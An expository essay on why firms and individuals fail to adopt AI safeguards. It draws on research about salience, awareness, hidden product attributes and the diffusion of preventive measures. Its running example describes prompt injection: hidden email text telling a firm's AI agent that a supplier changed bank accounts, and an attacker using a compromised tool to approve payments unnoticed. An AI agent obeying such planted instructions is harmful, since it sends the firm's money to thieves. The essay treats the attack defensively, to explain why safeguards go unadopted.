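# Why people do not adopt AI safety tools they do not know they need

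## What does it mean not to know that you need a safeguard?

AI safety tools, or safeguards, are products, settings, services and practices that lower the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. Some are cheap and work well, but many people and organisations that could use them do not. Price, inconvenience and weak incentives explain part of this. Another reason is that people do not look for protection against a danger they have never thought of. Researchers in public health, psychology, economics and computer security have studied this problem for decades, mostly with hazards much older than AI. Much of their work concerns salience, or how readily a danger or safeguard comes to mind when a person makes a decision.

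A hypothetical building-supplies wholesaler with a dozen staff connects an AI agent (software built on a language model that takes actions by itself) to its office mailbox. The agent reads incoming mail, answers customers, matches invoices to orders and pays the ones that match. Firms of this size already hear that they should want such agents. In a guide for small businesses, the Cyber Readiness Institute (2026) describes an agent that, unprompted, notices a delayed shipment, emails the customer an apology and offers a discount code.

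Nobody at the wholesaler has heard of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. An email can contain text, invisible to a person but readable by the agent, saying that a supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent may treat that text as an instruction from its owner. Attackers have started to try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Small firms are good targets for email fraud because their payment approvals often rest on trust and email, with no independent check, according to Australia's cyber security centre, cited in *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* (Dynamic Business, 2026).

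Remedies exist, and governments have published them. Six agencies from five countries wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and three of its recommendations fit the wholesaler closely. The firm should give the agent only the permissions its task requires, have a person approve consequential steps such as payments, and keep a log of what the agent does. One scenario in the guidance shows what happens otherwise. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, to save trouble. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. (The log is the weakest of the three safeguards here, because every action appears under the agent's own trusted identity and looks legitimate.)

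The wholesaler's owner looks for none of this. The owner compared agents on price and on how politely they wrote, and asked the vendor about both. The owner is unaware of prompt injection, which means not having the possibility in mind at all, rather than thinking it unlikely. Another owner might have heard of prompt injection, put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand and skipped the safeguards too, but would at least have an estimate to revise, which the wholesaler's owner does not.

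Marketers use the term "unsought goods" for products that buyers do not know about or do not normally think of buying. Common examples include fire extinguishers and life insurance. Nearly everyone has heard of both, so not knowing that a product exists can't be the only reason people don't look for it.

### Five reasons for one missing safeguard

At least five states of mind could lead a firm to let its AI agent pay invoices unchecked, and an outside observer would see the same behavior in each case.

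1. The owner does not know the danger.
2. The owner has read about prompt injection but knows no remedy, and supposes that the choice is between living with it and giving up the agent.
3. The owner knows the danger and the remedy and thinks that neither applies: the firm is too small for anyone to bother with.
4. The owner knows all this and takes it seriously, but does not think of it on the busy afternoon when the agent asks for access to the bank account.
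5. The owner thinks of it that afternoon and declines, because approving every payment by hand would eat up the time that the agent saves.

Forgetting is the clearest failure of salience, because the owner has the knowledge but does not think of it when it is needed. Not knowing about the danger is also a failure of salience, but only trivially, since people cannot think of something they have never heard of. The more basic problem is that they lack awareness, meaning the knowledge that a danger exists and that something can be done about it. A reminder does not help someone who never had this knowledge. An owner who knows of the attack but not of any remedy may find the danger very salient, but will not think of the safeguard.

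Declining a safeguard is not a failure of salience. It may even be sensible, and there is good evidence that people often decline safeguards knowingly. The owner who thinks the firm is too small is harder to classify. An owner who considered the risk and got the odds wrong made a mistake of judgement. But people can also say "it doesn't apply to us" when asked about something they have never considered, and in that case the problem is salience.

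Each of these states calls for a different remedy. News of the attack would help the first owner but not the last, who needs a quicker way to approve payments.

### Awareness, motivation and ability

Das, Faklaris and colleagues (2022), in *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)*, reviewed research on why ordinary computer users ignore security experts' recommendations, and sorted the reasons into three barriers. Awareness is whether a person understands the threats to their data, accounts and devices, and the measures experts recommend against them. Motivation is whether the person wants to use those measures. Ability is whether the person can act on that wish, which a confusing tool or advice full of jargon may prevent. The paper calls the three "non-independent and necessary prerequisites". In the wholesaler's case, the owner would have no reason to turn on payment approval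 even if the vendor made it free and put it one click away.

The framework also explains why awareness is so often low in security. Protective behaviour there is preventive. Its benefit is that something bad does not happen, so the owner notices nothing unusual when a payment check works. It is also secondary to what the owner is trying to do, such as answering mail. Finally, it is abstract. Few people can picture how a software update keeps an intruder out, though anyone can see how a heavy object keeps a door shut. As an example of slow uptake (starting to use a safeguard and continuing to use it), Das and colleagues point to two-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity besides the password. In early 2018, fewer than one in ten Google users had turned it on. That figure is now out of date, and we can't tell from it which of the barriers was responsible.

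Of the five states, ignorance of the danger and ignorance of the remedy fall under awareness. Thinking the danger irrelevant and declining the remedy belong mostly under motivation. Forgetting does not obviously fit anywhere, because Das and colleagues define awareness as a person's broad understanding and distinguish it from the momentary alertness that a warning produces. They draw on an older model by the behaviour researcher BJ Fogg, which treats the prompt to act as a condition separate from motivation and ability. That condition is worth keeping for anyone interested in salience, because an owner can understand prompt injection, want protection and know where the setting is, and still not think of it when it is needed.

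Awareness is necessary, however, only when people adopt a safeguard voluntarily. The review cites an earlier survey in which Das and co-workers asked 852 people what had prompted their recent security behaviour. Among people with little intention to behave securely, the most common answer was that somebody had forced them, for instance an employer or a service that required a new password. Such people can be protected without understanding the threat.

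### Unaware, unengaged, undecided

Public-health research divides the early part of the path more finely. Weinstein and Sandman (1992), in *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process*, proposed that people pass through distinct stages before they protect themselves. They begin unaware of the issue. They then become aware of it but remain unengaged, never having considered whether to do anything themselves. Next they try to decide, and after that they may decide to act, act, and, if the precaution needs repeating, keep it up. A separate seventh stage is for people who decide against the precaution.

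The model's most useful addition here is the unengaged stage, in which people know about a hazard but have never asked whether they should act on it. Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock (2008) argue in *The Precaution Adoption Process Model* that people can know a fair amount about a hazard and still be at this stage, because so many issues compete for their attention. Their example is radon, a radioactive gas that enters houses from the soil and is the second largest cause of lung cancer after smoking. In a 1986 survey of a high-risk part of New Jersey, every respondent knew what radon was and most answered more than half the questions on a knowledge test correctly, but half had never thought about testing their own homes. By 1988–89 the share in roughly the same region had fallen to 14%, so people can leave this stage quickly, although the two surveys used different samples and cannot show what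 changed people's minds.

Weinstein and colleagues also use the model to criticise theories that explain behaviour by weighing costs against benefits. In their view, such theories mainly describe people who are already deciding. A researcher who asked young adults in 1987 how likely they were to catch HIV, and how well various precautions worked, would have learned little, because most of them had not yet formed any beliefs about it. (Economic models of attention start from a similar gap between what a person could weigh and what they do weigh.) Likewise, if asked to rate the risk of prompt injection from one to five, the wholesaler's owner will probably give a number, but may have had no view of the risk before being asked.

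Forgetting enters this model late, after a person has decided to act. Weinstein and colleagues list reminders and other cues among the things likely to move people from deciding to acting. So low salience can prevent adoption both before a person has considered using a safeguard and after they have decided to use it.

### The radon experiment

If the stages are real, a message that helps people at one stage should do little for people at another. In *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues (1998) tested this prediction in Columbus, Ohio, where 64% to 75% of homes had radon above the level at which the US government recommends action. Home radon testing was convenient to study because it is cheap and a household needs to do it only once.

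All participants first watched a six-minute video of basic facts. The researchers then asked what they thought about testing, and kept those who were undecided or had decided to test but not yet done so. They randomly assigned these people to four groups. The first received nothing more. The second received a five-minute video on the high radon levels in local homes. The third received a five-minute video on how to choose, buy and use a test kit, and a form for ordering kits at $7 or $16. The fourth received both sets of material. Nine to ten weeks later, interviewers telephoned to find out who had ordered a test. The analysis covered 1,897 homeowners.

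| | Nothing more | Local risk | How to test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided people who moved at least one stage closer to testing | 18.8% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Undecided people who ordered a test | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| People already decided who ordered a test | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

The video about local risk more than doubled the share of undecided people who moved forward, but it produced no extra orders from them. For people who had already decided, hearing more about the risk made no significant difference, while instructions and an order form quadrupled orders. Anyone who measured only orders would have judged the risk video a failure, even though it helped undecided people move forward.

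Two results fit less neatly. The how-to video also persuaded many undecided people to test, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some viewers thought testing was so simple that they might as well do it. The barriers evidently affect one another, and making a safeguard easy to use can lead some people to want it. The second result concerns people who think that a danger applies to somebody else. The risk video gave the share of local homes with high radon as 73%, but viewers put their own chance at only 54%. They raised their estimates of their own risk, but raised their estimates of their neighbours' risk more, so the gap grew from 4.7 to 8.7 percentage points. The wholesaler's owner might likewise read about prompt injection and conclude that other firms should be careful.

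We can learn little about unawareness from the experiment because it left out the model's two earliest stages. Answering questions about radon would probably have moved people out of them. The most rigorous test of the model therefore covered only people who were already thinking about the problem. They were also an unusual group, since 77% were college graduates and all had agreed to watch videos about radon. The researchers said they had not proved that people pass through distinct stages. Ten years later, Weinstein and colleagues still thought it was too early for firm conclusions about the model. The model and the security framework also describe individuals, but in a firm, the person who has heard of prompt injection may not be the person who sets the agent's permissions.

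The recruitment calls give a rough picture of the early stages. Among Columbus homeowners who met the basic criteria, 29.2% had already tested their homes and 7.9% had decided to do so. Another 18.1% had decided not to test, and 20.4% had not made up their minds. The remaining homeowners were at the two earliest stages: 20.6% knew about radon but had never considered a test, and 3.8% did not know about it at all. Although radon had been publicized for years, about a third of those who had not tested had never heard of it or never considered a test, and about a quarter had considered testing and decided against it.

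### Uptake as a product of three shares

An invented example shows how much the early barriers can matter. Suppose 30% of small firms know about the danger and about payment approval as a remedy, 60% of those firms want it, and 80% of the firms that want it manage to set it up. Voluntary uptake is then 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 14.4%.

| | Aware | Willing | Able | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 60% | 80% | 14.4% |
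| Tool becomes effortless | 30% | 60% | 100% | 18.0% |
| Awareness doubles | 60% | 60% | 80% | 28.8% |
| Awareness doubles, newly aware half as willing | 60% | 45% on average | 80% | 21.6% |
| Awareness doubles and tool becomes effortless | 60% | 60% | 100% | 36.0% |

A vendor can raise adoption by at most 3.6 percentage points by improving the tool, because four in five of the people willing to use it already can. Raising awareness can add more, because awareness has more room to grow. If 90% of people were already aware and only 20% of the willing could use the tool, the vendor would gain more by improving it.

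The fourth row is probably more realistic than the third. Firms that already know about a danger are likely to include those with the most reason to care, so firms that learn of it later may be less interested. Doubling awareness still increases adoption more than making the tool effortless does, as long as more than 15% of the newly aware firms are willing, compared with 60% of the original group. If the share is below 15%, the vendor should work on the tool instead.

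Multiplying the shares is valid only if each is a share of the people who passed the previous step. If a survey finds that 60% of all firms are willing "in principle", that figure is not such a share, because most of those firms had never considered the matter until the interviewer raised it.

Real behaviour sometimes comes close to such a product. In the radon experiment, 36.4% of undecided people who received the how-to material moved forward, and 32.5% of already decided people who received it ordered a test. Multiplying the two predicts that 11.8% of the undecided would order a test, and 10.1% did. For people who received both kinds of material, the prediction was 19.5% and the result was 18.7%. Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues reported those two comparisons and found the agreement impressive. Results in the other two conditions were more mixed. For the risk video alone, the same calculation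 predicts 4.3%, and the result was 3.5%. For no further material, it predicts 1.5%, but the result was 5.1%, or about seven people where the calculation predicted about two. All four comparisons concern deciding and acting, so they do not directly support the awareness share, which matters most in the invented example.

The formula also leaves out forgetting. If only half of the firms that are aware, willing and able think of payment approval on the day they connect the agent, and the rest never go back to it, uptake falls from 14.4% to 7.2%. A survey of what those firms know, want and can do would not show why.

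## Why does an unnoticed danger create no demand?

An economist would normally expect people to adopt a safeguard that is worth more than it costs, but the ways they would come to do so all depend on somebody noticing something. Buyers compare products, learn from bad choices, or pay somebody to find out what they are missing. Rival sellers point out each other's faults, and satisfied users tell their friends. Researchers have worked out in some detail how each of these can fail.

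### What stands out in a purchase

Suppose a vendor offers the wholesaler's owner two AI agents, a cheap one and a safer one. The economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, modelled buyers whose attention goes to whatever stands out among the options. Such a buyer compares each feature of a product with the average for all the products under consideration. One measure of salience that fits the theory is

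salience = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

where a is the product's level of the feature and ā is the average level. Salience grows with distance from the average, but a given distance counts for less when the numbers are large. A $10 difference is obvious between two cheap bottles of wine and easy to overlook between two expensive ones.

The buyer then gives the more salient feature a weight of 2/(1 + δ) and the other feature a weight of 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ is between 0 and 1. When δ is 1, both weights equal 1, and the buyer subtracts the price from the quality (which the theory measures in dollars). As δ approaches 0, the buyer comes to consider only the more salient feature.

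In an invented example, the basic agent is worth $200 a month to the wholesaler and costs $40. The safer agent also checks payments, which prevents an average of $30 a month in losses, and costs $60. For the safer agent, price is more salient than quality, at 10/110 (about 0.09) compared with 15/445 (about 0.03). Price is also more salient for the basic agent. In the table, δ is 0.5.

| | Basic agent | Agent with payment checks |
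|---|---|---|
| Worth to the firm per month | $200 | $230 |
| Price | $40 | $60 |
| Worth minus price | $160 | $170 |
| Value to a buyer who overweights price | $80 | $73 |
| Price if both cost $120 more | $160 | $180 |
| Worth minus the higher price | $40 | $50 |
| Value to a buyer who now overweights quality | $160 | $187 |

At the original prices, the owner picks the basic agent and loses $10 a month as a result. Any buyer with δ below two-thirds would do the same. If both agents come with a $120 support contract, the $20 gap between them looks small, quality becomes the salient feature, and the owner buys the safer one. Bordalo and colleagues describe the same effect in a shopper who picks a $10 wine over a $20 one in a shop, then chooses the better wine in a restaurant that charges $50 and $60. The effect occurs only if the buyer expects the higher prices, because an unexpected increase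 draws attention to price.

The theory predicts that a separately priced AI safety option will sell badly beside a cheap product without it, and better as part of an expensive package. The formula also implies that if every agent on the market protects payments equally badly, none differs from the average, so protection has a salience of zero and buyers compare the agents on something else.

But Bordalo and colleagues assume that the buyer knows each product's quality as well as its price. An owner who has never heard of prompt injection sees two agents worth $200 each and buys the cheaper one, whatever the value of δ. The theory therefore explains why people give too little weight to a protection they know about. *Memory, Attention and Choice* (2015), by the same economists, adds limited recall, which brings the theory closer to describing an owner who knows about the danger but forgets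 it.

Buyers also use memory to judge how likely a danger is. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. It often works because common events are usually easier to recall, but other things also affect recall and cause systematic errors. Read the Sequences' online essay *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease actually killed about sixteen times as many.

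The two errors can add up. If the owner can't recall any firm that lost money to hidden text in an email, they may value the payment checks at $10 a month instead of $30. The safer agent then looks worse even to a buyer who weighs price and quality equally. The heuristic predicts that demand for safeguards will follow the stories people remember more closely than it follows the risk. It doesn't explain why someone would fail to consider the risk at all, because Tversky and Kahneman studied how people answer questions about frequency or probability, and the wholesaler's owner never asks such a question.

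### Experience teaches people about what they watch

A firm that buys the wrong product might still learn from using it. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, Indonesia, who had many chances to learn from experience. The farmers had grown seaweed for about 18 years on average, with a new crop about every five weeks. A farmer cuts pieces, called pods, from the last harvest, ties them to lines in shallow water and waits for them to grow.

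Hanna and colleagues surveyed 489 farmers. Nearly all could state the distance between their lines and had a view on the best distance between pods. But 86% could not say how large their pods were, and 87% would not guess what size was best. Pod sizes varied a lot within a single farmer's plot, so the farmers were not short of data.

The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. On 65 of the plots, the farmer cut pods as usual, and the researchers sorted them into small, medium and large and planted each group on separate lines. On the other 52, they planted pods of set weights and also compared spacings of 15 and 20 centimetres. The farmers were present for the planting and helped with the weighing.

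Pod size mattered. In the sorted plots, the typical farmer could have raised income by an estimated 7% by always using the best of the sizes already on the plot. In the plots with set weights, the estimated gain was 38%. Both estimates assume that seaweed prices would stay the same. The farmers did watch spacing, and theirs was already about right. For 80% of them, the better distance was 15 centimetres, roughly what they used.

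The farmers had seen the raw results of the trial, but the researchers found no significant change in pod size afterwards. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of results from his own plot, with the best size marked, and talked it through with him. Two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing a technique had risen by about 16 percentage points relative to a control group. Average pod size had fallen in both groups since the first survey, but by about 7 grams less among the farmers in the trial.

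The evidence for that last effect is fairly weak. It was significant only at the 10% level, and not significant in a stricter analysis that compared each farmer with himself (p = 0.14). The evidence that farmers responded differently before and after they received the summary was much stronger (p = 0.003).

Hanna and colleagues explain the result with a model in which paying attention takes effort. A farmer starts with some belief about whether each input matters, and tracks only those that seem worth the effort. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 1% chance that pod size matters, in which case getting it right would be worth $500, and tracking it would take effort the farmer values at $10. The expected benefit is only $5, so the farmer ignores pod size. If it does matter, the farmer keeps losing $500 and never finds out, because the evidence is in data the farmer does not look at. Hanna and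 colleagues prove that such losses have no upper limit, however little effort attention takes.

The same model implies that people will miss more in complicated technologies. If each of N inputs matters with probability p, and the user has probability q of thinking that any given input is likely to matter, the chance of dismissing at least one important input is 1 − (pq + 1 − p)^N. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.8, that chance is 18% for five inputs and 87% for fifty. Experience with an older technology can also mislead. Hanna and colleagues cite farmers in northern India who did not clean the air filters on their new tractors and put blankets over the hoods in cold weather, which can make the engine overheat. They may have been treating the tractors like the bullocks they had used before. The wholesaler's owner, who has spent years watching email for suspicious links and attachments, may see no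 reason to worry about ordinary text.

So giving a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) a complete log of what its agent does may change nothing. A short summary, such as a list of that month's payments to new bank accounts, might do more. The source of the information may matter too. About 40% of the seaweed farmers said they would change their methods because of results on other plots, but only about 10% said they would do so if a government or charity recommended it, or on a friend's advice.

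The comparison with AI has an important limit. Every harvest gave the farmers hundreds of results, but a small firm may suffer only one attack on its agent, or none. The firm could then learn nothing from a summary of its own records. Hanna and colleagues also distinguish their farmers from people who are unaware, because the farmers knew that pods had a size but thought it unimportant.

### A low probability and a missing possibility

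Economists usually describe uncertainty with a state space, which is a list of all the ways the world might be. An owner who puts the chance of prompt injection at one in a thousand has it on the list, but an owner who has never heard of it does not, and so divides all the probability among the other entries.

An owner who suspects a danger has a reason to pay to learn more about it. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the firm's agent is vulnerable. A vulnerable agent would cost the firm an average of $5,000 a year, and a safeguard costs $1,000. The expected loss is $500, so the owner does without the safeguard. With a reliable test, the owner would buy the safeguard only if the agent failed, and the expected cost would fall to 10% of $1,000, or $100. The owner should therefore be willing to pay up to $400 for the test.

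An unaware owner can't calculate what a test is worth, because that requires listing its possible results and deciding what to do after each one. The owner's list doesn't include "The agent is vulnerable to hidden instructions", so they can't plan for that result or calculate what finding it would save. Being unaware of a danger is different from giving it a probability of zero. An owner who has considered prompt injection and ruled it out completely also sees no value in a test, but by the usual rules of probability no evidence can raise an estimate of zero, whereas the unaware owner might start to worry after a single conversation.

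Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that the usual tools cannot describe unawareness as a kind of incomplete knowledge. In their opening example, a dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at an intruding dog. Neither made a sound, so Sherlock Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson draws no conclusion from the silence and still thinks there could have been a human intruder, a dog or no intruder at all. He doesn't know whether there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, which looks like unawareness. But the model implies that he is aware of being unaware of this very possibility, which makes no sense.

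Their general argument needs three assumptions about a person who is unaware of some event E:

- The person does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it.
- The person can never know that they are unaware of E in particular.
- The person is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Write U(E) for the states in which the person is unaware of E, K(E) for the states in which the person knows E, ¬ for "not", and Ω for the set of all states. The assumptions then give

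U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω)

Nobody can know that they are unaware of prompt injection, so the statement "the owner does not know that the owner is unaware of prompt injection" is true in every state. An unaware owner does not know that statement. But a standard model represents each statement by the set of states in which it is true, so it treats all statements that are always true as the same. In such a model, the unaware owner also does not know that an invoice is an invoice.

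In most models, people know everything that is always true, so nobody can be unaware of anything. In other models, people need not know all such truths, but anyone who knows one thing also knows whatever follows from it. In these models, anyone who is unaware of something knows nothing at all. Dekel and colleagues try a much weaker assumption, that a person who is aware of something knows the obvious truths about it, such as "if it happens, it happens". Under this assumption, a person who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

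The theorem concerns one family of models, and economists can build others. Dekel and colleagues sketch one in which a statement may be neither true nor false in the world as the person imagines it. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a more general model in which several people can be unaware of different things. Some philosophers also argue that standard models can handle certain kinds of awareness. None of this work measures how many people are unaware of a given danger, but it gives a practical reason to distrust any calculation that treats unaware people as if they had a low estimate of the risk. Such a calculation would predict that they buy a safeguard once it is cheap enough, when they would not look for it at any price.

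People who do not know about a specific danger might still buy more general protection. Dekel and colleagues accept that a person can know that there is *something* they have not thought of. The economist Oliver Hart, for example, did not foresee that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wanted for his new house, but anyone who builds a house can expect some surprise like that. Similarly, the wholesaler's owner could hire an expert to look for problems with the agent. AI assurance, meaning the testing, auditing and certifying of AI systems, could therefore have a market among such people, although they would have trouble deciding how much to pay.

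### Why competitors keep quiet

An owner can be suspicious of a vendor's silence about prompt injection only if they know there is something to mention. Economists have long argued that sellers reveal everything to fully rational buyers, because such buyers assume the worst about anything a seller hides. That pressure to disclose is missing when buyers don't know about the danger, although a seller with a safer product would still seem to have good reason to tell them.

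*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) studied extra charges that sellers hide and some buyers overlook, which it calls shrouded attributes. It showed that competitors may not tell these buyers about the charges even when advertising is free. For example, ink cartridges can cost ten times as much as the printer over its life, but in one survey only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

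Gabaix and Laibson's main example is a hotel. A room costs the Hilton $100 to provide, and the typical guest also spends $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 for everything and considers warning the Hilton's guests about the extras. A guest who hears the warning can avoid them with steps such as bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, which cost $10 in inconvenience. The Hilton then costs this guest $90 in all, still less than Transparent's $100. The warning helps the guest, hurts the Hilton and brings Transparent no business. They call this the "curse of debiasing".

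Hiding the charges works only if enough guests overlook them. If 60% do, the Hilton earns an average of $12 per guest from extras and can charge $88 for the room. For an informed guest, the room price plus $10 of inconvenience from avoiding the extras comes to $98, so they still choose the Hilton. If only 40% overlook the extras, the room price rises to $92 and the informed guest's total to $102, so they choose Transparent instead. In general, sellers can keep a charge hidden when the share of unaware buyers exceeds the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the highest charge a seller can impose. In this example, the threshold is $10/$20, or half.

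The same reasoning applies to some AI safeguards. Suppose one vendor sells an agent for $40 a month with payment approval switched off, and another sells a safer agent for $60. The second vendor explains prompt injection to the first vendor's customers. If those customers can switch on approval themselves with effort they value at $10, they will do that and stay, because moving would cost them $20 more. They will move if they value the effort at more than $20, say $25. A competitor therefore gains least from publicizing a danger when the remedy is easy, so rivals may have no reason to promote the easiest safeguards. A warning might also put some customers off AI agents altogether, which would help neither vendor.

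The comparison between hidden prices and hidden dangers has limits. The Hilton's unaware guests pay for everyone's cheap rooms, but when a criminal robs a firm through its agent, the vendor gets none of the money. The vendor can only fund a discount by saving on building and supporting safeguards, so the formula for the share of unaware buyers doesn't apply directly. Hotel guests also see the charge eventually and can learn to avoid it. Gabaix and Laibson expect many hidden fees to fade as customers gain experience, though new customers keep arriving and sellers invent new fees. A firm that goes a year without an attack gets no similar experience to teach it about the danger.

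Some companies do profit from telling agent users about the danger, because they sell protection separately rather than as a feature of their own agent. The security company Barracuda, for example, publicized the phishing emails aimed at AI assistants. Such companies have less reason to publicize remedies that customers can apply for free.

### When success is an event that does not happen

That leaves word of mouth. The communication scholar Everett Rogers studied how new ideas and products spread, including those that people adopt to prevent something. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) described these as requiring action at one time to avoid an unwanted condition later, and attributed their slow spread partly to their delayed rewards. The reward is also uncertain, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give seat belts and condoms as examples.

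Such a benefit is hard to see. Suppose that payment approval cuts a firm's yearly chance of losing money through its agent by three-quarters, from 2% to 0.5%. After a year, 98% of the firms without it and 99.5% of the firms with it will have had no such loss. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need to follow nearly 900 firms of each kind for the year. An owner who asks a few friends in the trade will hear only that approving payments is a nuisance. The benefit of the agent, however, is visible on the first morning, when it answers the mail.

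On this account, firms should adopt AI agents much faster than their safeguards, even when they hear about both at the same time. Safeguards with an immediate benefit should spread faster than those without one. A payment check that also catches duplicate invoices, for instance, would give its owner something to mention to other people.

Rogers's own cases suggest that delayed and invisible rewards are only part of the explanation. *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003) describes how Captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of four ships bound for India in 1601. They stayed healthy, while scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships by the middle of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice for all its crews until 1795, although it readily accepted new ships and guns. The danger was well known and the benefit was clear within months, but other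 remedies had supporters, and the naval doctor who confirmed the result in 1747 was not prominent enough to get much attention.

Another case comes from Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families, where a health worker spent two years trying to persuade people to boil their drinking water. She visited every home several times, and 21 of them between 15 and 25 times. Eleven families began boiling their water. The villagers must have known what she was recommending, but by local custom only sick people drank boiled water. Many also found her explanation hard to believe, including one woman who asked how germs could survive in water that would drown a person.

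## Why can people not ask for protection they have not imagined?

The health worker in Los Molinas went from door to door, but sellers of safeguards mostly wait for customers to come to them. An unmet need (a danger that someone faces without adequate protection) therefore leads to a sale only if the customer can ask for protection. Many customers can't ask because their need is unvoiced, meaning that they have not recognized it or cannot put it into words.

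### From unease to a question

Reference librarians face a milder form of this problem every day, because their visitors have to describe something they do not know. For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, Taylor (1968) interviewed specialist librarians about how they handle it and described four levels of need. The right-hand column applies these levels to the wholesaler's owner, who in this version has begun to worry about the agent.

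| Level | What the person has | The wholesaler's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | An unexpressed need, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction | Feels uneasy when the agent pays a bill |
| Conscious need | An ambiguous, rambling description in the mind | "It reads everything, and it can pay people, and I never see it happen" |
| Formalized need | A clear statement of the question | "How do I stop it paying the wrong account?" |
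| Compromised need | The question as put to the library, reworded to fit what the library seems to offer | "Can I set a monthly spending limit?" |

The owner asks for a spending limit because other software has one. A vendor who adds it meets the request, but a thief can still collect any payment below the limit. Taylor thought a good librarian works back from the compromised question to the formalized need, and if possible to the conscious one. One librarian described an engineer who wanted material on "contact terminals". It took several exchanges to establish that he meant terminals with wrapped wires, not soldered ones.

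A person can stop at any of these levels, or can form a question and still not ask it. Taylor noted that many library users never ask a librarian for help. He reported no counts, so how many stop at each point is unknown, and the levels came from earlier work, not from the interviews. The levels also describe people who already sense that something is missing. An owner who has never heard of prompt injection and feels no unease about the agent has not reached even the first level, which is a vague dissatisfaction.

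### Needs that take shape along with the technology

With a new technology, the product that would meet a need may not exist yet, and neither buyers nor makers can say exactly what it should do. Innovation researchers use the term "demand articulation" for how users, makers and others gradually work out what they need from a technology as they learn what it can do. For example, people wanted to talk over long distances before mobile phones existed, but nobody could have given a manufacturer a specification for text messaging.

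In the 1970s the economist Morris Teubal ranked the signals that makers receive from their market by how specific they are. From vaguest to most specific, they concern a need (not losing money to fraud), a class of product (some control over AI agents), its basic functions (a person approves payments to new accounts), and its specifications (approval by phone for anything over $500). Buyers of familiar products often give specifications, but a maker of safeguards for AI agents may wait a long time for them.

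Makers have good reason not to wait for customers to ask for protection. Project SAPPHO, a British study from the 1970s, compared successful innovations with similar ones that failed, and found that understanding users' needs distinguished the successes more clearly than any other factor it measured. But much of this understanding comes from use. Customers who use an AI agent learn to ask for a faster or politer one, but seldom for a safer one, because attacks are rare.

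### What a vendor's records leave out

Feature requests come only from customers who have reached the last of Taylor's levels and then written in. Satisfaction surveys mostly compare a product with what customers expected of it, and an owner who never expected the agent to resist hidden instructions will not rate it lower for obeying them. Sales figures cover only products already on sale, and do not show why an owner did not buy one.

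Silence from customers is therefore ambiguous. Suppose that three in every hundred customers ask a vendor for payment approval. Each of these invented groups of customers would produce that number:

| Customers | Know the danger | Of those, want approval | Of those, ask for it | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unaware | 10% | 60% | 50% | 3 |
| Mostly uninterested | 100% | 6% | 50% | 3 |
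| Mostly quiet | 50% | 60% | 10% | 3 |

The vendor can reasonably drop the idea if customers are mostly uninterested, but it should tell them about the attack if they are mostly unaware. If they are mostly quiet, 30 in every hundred already want the feature and 27 of them have said nothing. Those 27 may assume that the vendor can't provide it, or may not want to be a nuisance. One of the librarians Taylor interviewed was amazed at how many visitors stood diffidently at the desk and apologized for interrupting. The vendor can't find out which kind of customers it has by counting requests more carefully.

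### The gulf of envisioning

Conventional software shows users some of what they can ask for. An owner who sees "Require approval" in a menu learns that approval is possible. A system built on a language model often has only an empty text box, and the system must either guess or ignore whatever the user leaves out of the request.

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, describe the resulting difficulty. The "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between what a person first has in mind and a prompt that would get a good result from the model. They divide it into three gaps:

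- **Capability gap:** the person does not know how the task should be done, and so cannot set it properly.
- **Instruction gap:** the person cannot find words that the model will interpret as intended.
- **Intentionality gap:** the person has no clear idea of what the result should be like, and so cannot judge whether the model has delivered it.

Their example is a toast for a retiring friend. If the user just requests a toast, the result is generic. A better prompt specifies a five-minute toast for a retirement party, with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course. Writing that prompt takes some of the same planning as writing the toast by hand.

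Delegating a task also removes reminders. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that people who explain how to make a sandwich without making one miss the cues that come from doing it. Similarly, a programmer who writes a login page by hand has to decide how to store the passwords, but someone who asks an AI system for the page doesn't get that reminder.

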